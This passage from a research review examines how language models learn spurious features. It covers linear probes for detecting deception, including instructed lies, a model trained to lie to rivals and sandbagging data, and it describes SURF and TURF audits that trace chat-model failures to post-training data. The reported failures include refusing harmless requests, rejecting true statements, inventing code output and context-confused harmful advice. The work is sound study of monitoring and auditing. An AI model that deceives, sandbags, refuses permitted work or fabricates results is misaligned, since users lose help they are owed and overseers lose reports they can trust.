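A probe that detected false answers should have an AUROC near 0.5 when distinguishing honest answers from failed lies, in which the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. Kumar's probes scored 0.999 on failed lies and 0.998 on successful ones at 4 billion parameters, and 0.998 and 1.000 at 27 billion. They apparently detect the instruction to lie, or a state the instruction causes, regardless of the model's answer.

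Kumar points out that such a state could be an intention to deceive, which would be worth monitoring. These experiments can't distinguish an intention from a trace of the prompt. Adding styles doesn't help, because the deceptive answers in each new style still follow an instruction to lie. A developer can read her own system prompts, so she needs the probe to detect when a model lies without being told to.

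An instruction may also be easy to detect in a small model, which could explain why Kumar's probe was already nearly perfect at 1 billion parameters. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. In tests of whether a model followed a hidden cue, *Telling FIBS* (2026) also found detection weakest on the two models with the fewest active parameters (those used for any one token). Its probes were trained only on falsehoods about the context but transferred well to falsehoods about the model itself. How easy small models look to monitor seems to depend a lot on what the probe can use to separate the classes.

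### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) constructs a case in which a probe's training data are perfectly confounded. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
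| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A developer might fit a truth probe to conversations with allies, where she expects honest answers. In those conversations the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, so she can't tell from her labels which one the probe detects. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, a probe fitted to ally conversations had an AUROC in rival conversations of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it, because a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations.

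The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from breaking the confound. It does show that the truth was still decodable. The game is also very simple, with the secret bit written in the prompt, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. If so, it wouldn't help detect lies about something the model learned in pretraining.

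The results also depended on the layer. In the models whose final-layer probe ranked the truth backwards, a probe fitted to ally conversations reached 1.000 at some earlier layers. A plausible explanation is that early layers mostly hold what the prompt stated, while later layers also hold the answer the model is about to give.

Jayabahu then tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. With a new probe fitted for each version, the AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe fitted under a reference instruction, it ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies. The new probe evidently relied on a different feature, even though the model's weights were the same.

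Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so researchers have to fit a separate probe for each. If two features are confounded, a difference in AUROC between sizes could come from the models or from which feature each probe happened to learn.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Kumar also tested each probe on kinds of deception it wasn't trained on. When a probe trained on deceptive role-play was tested on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, its AUROC was 0.854 at 4 billion parameters but only 0.222 at 27 billion. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.147 on the same data at 27 billion. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more separate as models grow.

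A score of 0.147 still indicates a signal, though, because reversing the probe would give 0.853. As in Jayabahu's game, the probe may track a feature that accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other. The individual scores also call for some caution, because Kumar reports an average of 0.602 for the transfers at 27 billion parameters in a follow-up check, while the scores in the original table average 0.418.

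Other evidence suggests that different kinds of deception partly share a signal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 kinds of deception on Gemma 2 9B. For eight kinds, the probe trained on that kind was among the three best at detecting it, and many of the probes detected kinds such as evasion and forgery well. If a shared signal exists, the practical problem is training a probe that uses it.

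In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie, then tested it on three other datasets. In two of these, the model acts as a trader who has used insider information. In the third, it *sandbags*, or deliberately underperforms, on some tasks.

They first broke the role-play activations into *principal components*, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. A new probe trained on the test data could separate honest from deceptive answers well using only these components, so the components contained the necessary information. Next, they searched for the few components that worked best for a probe trained only on role-play, and found that between 8 and 15 were enough.

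| Test data | Role-play probe, all activations | Role-play probe, best few components | Probe trained on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The search for the best components used labels from the test data, so a developer facing an unknown kind of deception couldn't repeat it. It does show that the role-play probe failed because of the features it relied on. Choosing the components with the most variation, or those the role-play probe weighted most heavily, didn't fix this on the two datasets in the table. Several of the heavily weighted components seemed to track surface wording, such as an explicit "No" at the start of an answer. The components that transferred to more than one dataset included one that contrasted deflecting a question with giving details.

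Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe each component from its most extreme examples and to rate how well it would transfer. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on reporting insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the best few components. It scored only 0.662 on sandbagging. Like SHIFT, which lets a person remove a shortcut by inspecting units, the method needs no labels from the new setting. So far it has been tried with only one model and one training dataset.

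Small datasets make this problem worse. As *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes, when a probe has fewer examples than dimensions, many directions fit the training data. The role-play data contain 231 usable examples, while each activation of this model has 4,096 numbers. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and fitted another probe. They found about 20 directions that carried information about deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Probes on larger models may thus have more ways to detect deception in the training data, and some of these may not transfer.

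A probe's reliability may also depend on who wrote its training answers. Yoo and Skapars cite work by Kirch and colleagues on off-policy training data, meaning answers not written by the model being probed, and say that probes that seem strong on familiar data can be unreliable elsewhere. Off-policy answers are easy to produce, but they raise the same doubt as the fixed replies in the sycophancy dataset. *The Geometry of Lies* also reports that a probe trained on data pooled from several settings did about as well as the best probe from a single setting. With pooled data, a developer would not have to guess which setting transfers best.

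### What a probe's score is built from

In the studies above, researchers inferred what a probe detects from the cases where it fails. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead traced the computation that produces a probe's score, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced part of each layer with a *transcoder*, a network that approximates that part's computation using units, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder approximates activations in a similar way. Researchers normally use transcoders to trace which units raised the probability of the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced which units raised a probe's score, and compared the two sets.

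They then deleted units that appeared in only one set, or in both, and recorded the probe's score and whether the most likely next token changed.

| Units deleted | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's set | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's set | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
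| In both sets | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, some of the model's units strongly affect the probe's output but not the next-token prediction. This is direct evidence that a language model can represent a feature without using it for its immediate output, though the same units could still affect later tokens. This result makes sense for text such as a news report that quotes an insult, where the model should recognise the insult and continue neutrally.

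Palit and colleagues conclude that language models use separate mechanisms for knowing and saying. Their results support this less well for truthfulness, where the probe's score depended mostly on units that also affected the next token. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the units found only in the truthfulness probe's set had almost no effect on the probe's score.

They also found that the shape of these traced networks predicts how accurate a probe will be at a given layer, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. The test held out individual layers, but the predictive model could still learn from other layers for the same concept. Neighbouring layers beyond the early ones share most of their units, so some of this success may come from interpolating between them. Holding out a whole concept would better test whether the method could help with a new safety-relevant feature.

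Most of the signal that the probes read for toxicity came from two units in the first layer, one for insults about mental capacity and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative unit for sentiment responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that a text is a review. For truthfulness, one of the main units responded to names of cities and countries, which helps detect false statements like "The capital of France is Berlin". A probe that relies on this unit could detect such statements but miss a lie about a date.

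## Post-trained and released chat models

Most people use language models as chat assistants, which write whole answers rather than output a label as a classifier does. Developers post-train these models on many separate datasets, each meant to teach a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests or working through mathematics problems. If all the examples of a behaviour share some other property, the model may learn to show the behaviour whenever that property is present.

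### From labels to behaviour

The researchers who ran the feature contests on Qwen3-1.7B also tested whether a learned behaviour depends on the same feature as a learned label. They trained models to respond differently to two confounded classes, for instance cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other. Suppose the cheerful class is Spanish code and the gloomy one is English prose. If a classifier trained on these passages relies on language, the test is whether the retrained model also responds cheerfully to Spanish prose. In other versions, the model learned to lie to one class and tell the truth to the other, or to be sycophantic to one and candid to the other.

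For pairs of features with a clear winner, the behaviour always followed the feature that the classifier had chosen. The researchers report an *inheritance margin*,

$$2r - 1,$$

where $r$ is the share of responses in which the behaviour follows the classifier's feature. A margin of 1 means that it always does, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that it always follows the other feature. The average margin was 0.80, so about 90% of responses followed the classifier's feature. For behaviours closer to safety training, the margin was 0.83 for refusal, 0.60 for caution and 0.56 for disclosure, or about 92%, 80% and 78% of responses.

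These figures leave out near-ties and come from the earlier set of 21 features, which lacks many of the safety-relevant ones. The missing features matter less here because lying and refusal are the model's responses in these tests, rather than features of the passage. A model can apparently learn to lie in response to Spanish, even though lying is a weak feature when a classifier has to detect it.

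The training method made almost no difference. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to reproduce given answers, while *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raises the likelihood of a better answer relative to a worse one. On the feature pairs trained both ways, the margins were 0.81 and 0.80. The researchers also trained a *reward model*, which scores answers so that developers can train a chat model to write higher-scoring ones. When answer quality correlated with style, the reward model relied on the same style feature as the classifier.

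The post-training method can matter when a spurious correlation is imperfect. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared training data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation. Preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depend heavily on context. Even at 90%, some examples contradict the shortcut, and how much a model learns from them may depend on the method.

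### Searching for misplaced behaviour

An auditor of a finished chat model doesn't know which features its developer accidentally confounded, so she has to search for them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a tool for this search. The title refers to the separate chunks of data that developers combine in post-training.

SURF starts with a description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model writes prompts that combine up to five randomly chosen attributes. The audited model answers them, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

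$$w(a) = \sum_{j:\,a \in A_j} s_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the set of attributes in stored prompt $j$ and $s_j$ is its score. Attributes with higher weights are more likely to appear in the next round. Suppose a formal mathematics prompt scored 90, a formal yes-or-no question scored 80, and an informal mathematics prompt scored 40. Formality then has a weight of 170, mathematics 130 and the yes-or-no format 80, so the next draw picks formality about 45% of the time.

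One search found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently had the right sum, but it relied on some feature of the question that led it to reject the sum whether or not it was true.

Murray and colleagues asked Haiku about 2+5=7 in many wordings, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They found no clear pattern in the syntax or formatting, so it is hard to tell which feature of the wording Haiku relied on.

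The table gives the share of SURF's final 75 answers that showed each failure, for some of the models tested.

| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Writes unneeded code | Focuses on the task and ignores other needs, such as distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 15% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% | 39% |
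| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% | 100% |

With typical settings, SURF tries tens of thousands of prompts and keeps the 75 worst results, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means only that SURF found enough failures to fill the list. A low figure could mean that the model is robust or that the search went badly. The failures were reproducible, though. When the researchers reworded the top prompts and sampled new answers, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of cases, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

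The Claude results can't isolate the effect of model size, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes or full training data of these models. Opus, the top tier of that generation, refused harmless requests less often than Haiku, the lowest, which might suggest that larger models refuse them less. But Opus also produced unneeded code most often of the three, and Sonnet ignored the user's other needs far more often than Haiku.

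### Tracing a failure to its training data

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1, is more informative because Ai2 released the model's post-training data. Murray and colleagues wrote a second tool, TURF, that searches this data for the cause of a failure.

A language model first lists ten attributes for each training prompt and each training answer, and TURF groups similar prompt attributes. For a failed answer, TURF identifies the attributes responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data. It then counts how often each prompt attribute accompanies them. The suspected trigger is whichever of the failing prompt's attributes has the highest count.

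Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had requested. TURF found formal, elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset.

An attribute that is common throughout the training data would also appear in many matches, so a high count isn't proof. Retraining gives much stronger evidence. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 questions that credit someone with an invention they didn't make, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the mistake. The trained model denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. In the terms used earlier, the question format and the false premise were confounded, and the Franklin question was a conflict cell because it had the same format but a true premise.

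Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these corrections and of true invention questions with ordinary answers. Removing corrections and adding true questions each reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. This applies the remedy of adding a third cell, used in the feature contests, to written answers. The background rate of denials also fell when they removed the rest of a larger dataset that teaches the model to push back against users, so a behaviour can depend on several datasets.

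Another test looked for the source of Tülu 3's habit of ending two-part mathematics solutions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appeared in 93% of training answers to problems laid out in two parts. Models trained on the same data without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as its source.

Such links can also affect benchmark scores. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets contains many prompts with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the dataset's answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to mathematics problems without changing their content increased Tülu 3's use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy. A developer who compared models on the problems with added LaTeX would partly be measuring how the models react to LaTeX.

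Extra text in the prompt can suppress these behaviours. Claude models failed much less often with Anthropic's published system prompts. These prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail, but that may not be the only reason they work. Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when other conversations came before the invention questions, even when those conversations contained the same kind of denial. Any added text may make the prompt less like the short ones on which the model learned the shortcut. This is another reason to compare an instruction with a neutral prompt, as the naming experiments did.

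### Tülu 3 at three sizes

Tülu 3 has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had the same supervised fine-tuning data and similar later training, so they are much better than the Claude models for comparing sizes.

Murray and colleagues measured three links that the models had learned from the data. The models gave short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, left out the usual introduction when a prompt contained "Write a Python function", and used a particular solution format when a mathematics problem gave a character's backstory. For each link, the researchers added the trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour occurred. For example, if 20% of answers were short in English and 80% in Malay, the effect would be 60 percentage points.

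The 8-billion-parameter model was the most consistently affected, but all three sizes had clearly learned the links, and the researchers saw no obvious trend with size. The small model may stand out partly because the researchers chose the behaviours using it as their main test model, and behaviours that are strong in one model tend to look weaker in others. The Malay result could also depend on how well each model writes Malay, which probably varies with size. A comparison of only three behaviours could easily miss a moderate effect of size, but it does show that a model with 405 billion parameters can still learn such links.

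Later training stages did not reliably remove these links either. Murray and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some links weakened and others strengthened, but they generally did not disappear. This is compatible with the feature contests, where supervised fine-tuning and DPO had nearly equal inheritance margins. Both methods used the same confound in those contests, whereas Tülu 3's later stages used different data, which could strengthen or weaken an existing link.

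### Sentence structure as a cue to subject area

To test OLMo-2 models of three sizes, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* fine-tuned them to complete pairs of facts, such as a place and its country. It deliberately introduced a confound by giving each subject area its own part-of-speech pattern. The wording was neutral, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so it did not reveal which fact the model should give.

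They then tested the same facts with sentence patterns from other subject areas, with random words in the original pattern, and with a paraphrase that changed the pattern but kept the meaning. These are the accuracies of the instruction-tuned models:

| Model size | Original pattern | Pattern from another subject area | Original pattern, random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 24% | 53% |
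| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 22% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 13% | 84% |

Scores fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the pattern changed, and the largest model's score fell the most. The versions without instruction tuning lost 45 to 57 points, again with no improvement at 13 billion parameters. The larger models did handle paraphrases much better, so a developer who tested only paraphrases could conclude that increasing model size had solved the problem.

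The models used the sentence's pattern to decide which fact to give, but the drop in accuracy overstates the problem. For Catalonia, the expected answer was "Spain", but a model answered "province" when the sentence had a pattern that meant "what kind of thing is this?" in training. This was a reasonable guess, since the neutral wording didn't specify the question.

The models also can't be relying on the part-of-speech pattern alone, because their accuracy was very low when random words filled the same pattern. The researchers argue that structure can override meaning, since replacing words with their antonyms barely reduced accuracy. But some of these replacements cancel each other out. For example, one template changed "have a fundamental association" to "lack a superficial detachment", which means roughly the same thing.

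The study also tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. On a sentiment task with synonyms in the prompt, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o when the sentence pattern was unfamiliar. However, the test counts a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. Some patterns may be harder to understand, which would produce a gap even in a model that had never linked patterns to subject areas. The study also reports that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

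### Good advice in the wrong context

Unlike the failures described so far, which come from links between a behaviour and an irrelevant cue, those in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) involve behaviour that is appropriate in the training context but harmful in a similar one. In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of sensible advice to keep or share data, such as keeping raw sound recordings from a wildlife survey. When asked about a smart-home service that records background noise, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B recommended keeping the raw recordings, partly because they can reveal when people are at home.

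Two similar experiments used other topics. One trained models on selecting farm animals by sex and tested them on equal treatment of men and women. The other trained models on factual descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and tested them on human safety. A language model judged which answers were misaligned, and the table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning.

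| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

The larger model in each family did better in some columns and worse in others, so these small models show no clear effect of size. The researchers measured these rates on questions they had designed to resemble the training questions. Fine-tuning made little difference on general safety tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

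To find out what triggered the advice, the researchers reworded the privacy questions as much as possible while keeping their meaning. They also removed the 20 input words that most raised the probability of the trained advice. Both changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but it stayed well above the rate before fine-tuning, so individual words explain only part of the effect. The rewordings kept the same underlying request, so the trigger could be the request's meaning, such as a choice between keeping and deleting data. Testing this would require conflict cells that separate the request from the context.

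The models' activations fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, last-token activations on the test questions were about as similar to those on the training questions as the training questions' activations were to each other. Fine-tuning then shifted both in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues subtracted the test questions' average activation during training, misalignment fell substantially in most settings. But the models also learned less of the training data (average final loss was 1.32, compared with 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning), so weaker training could explain part of the improvement.

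A general reminder in the prompt that appropriate behaviour depends on context improved results on privacy by at most six percentage points, and sometimes made the other two problems worse. Worked examples of good answers in the test context almost eliminated the problem in nearly every case. The reminder didn't specify which difference between contexts mattered, so its weak effect isn't evidence against prompts that specify the intended feature. An instruction to consider whether the data belongs to private individuals might work better, but the researchers did not test one.

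Training data from the test context also worked far better than general safety data. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions returned misalignment to its original level, while 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it. As with counterexamples in the feature contests, a developer can fix the problem with few examples if she knows where it will occur.

The problem also appeared with existing data. The researchers selected 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, in which the model chooses between harmless options, such as vehicles that can or can't get a flat tyre. Models fine-tuned on these examples were more willing to choose between job applicants by age, disability or religion than models fine-tuned on 391 random Dolly examples.

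### Auditing without the training data

An auditor can create conflicting prompts for a closed model without seeing its training data. If Claude Haiku rejects a true sum, the auditor knows something other than truth affected the answer. But without knowing which combinations appeared in training, the auditor can't tell whether the model learned a confound, learned a rule intended for other cases, or never learned the task properly. The retraining tests on Tülu 3 could distinguish these explanations only because Ai2 had published the data.

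Open data has allowed similar work on harmful requests. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that began to comply with some harmful requests during DPO. The company used probes to find the responsible training examples, and removing them before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. Goodfire also claims that it can predict from preference data which behaviours DPO will strengthen, with an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning the predictions account for 90% of the variation in what the model learned. Ai2 (2026) presents the work as a use of its open post-training data and tools.

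A search also can't establish that a model is free of shortcuts. SURF's list of attributes comes from Tülu 3's training prompts, so it may never test a cue found only in another company's data. It also tested only single questions, while a chat model may rely on something a user mentioned much earlier in a conversation.

Comparing sizes is even harder, since closed models rarely differ in size alone. A developer could run the comparison on its own models by post-training each size on the same data, with a known confound planted in it, and then measuring the conflict cells.
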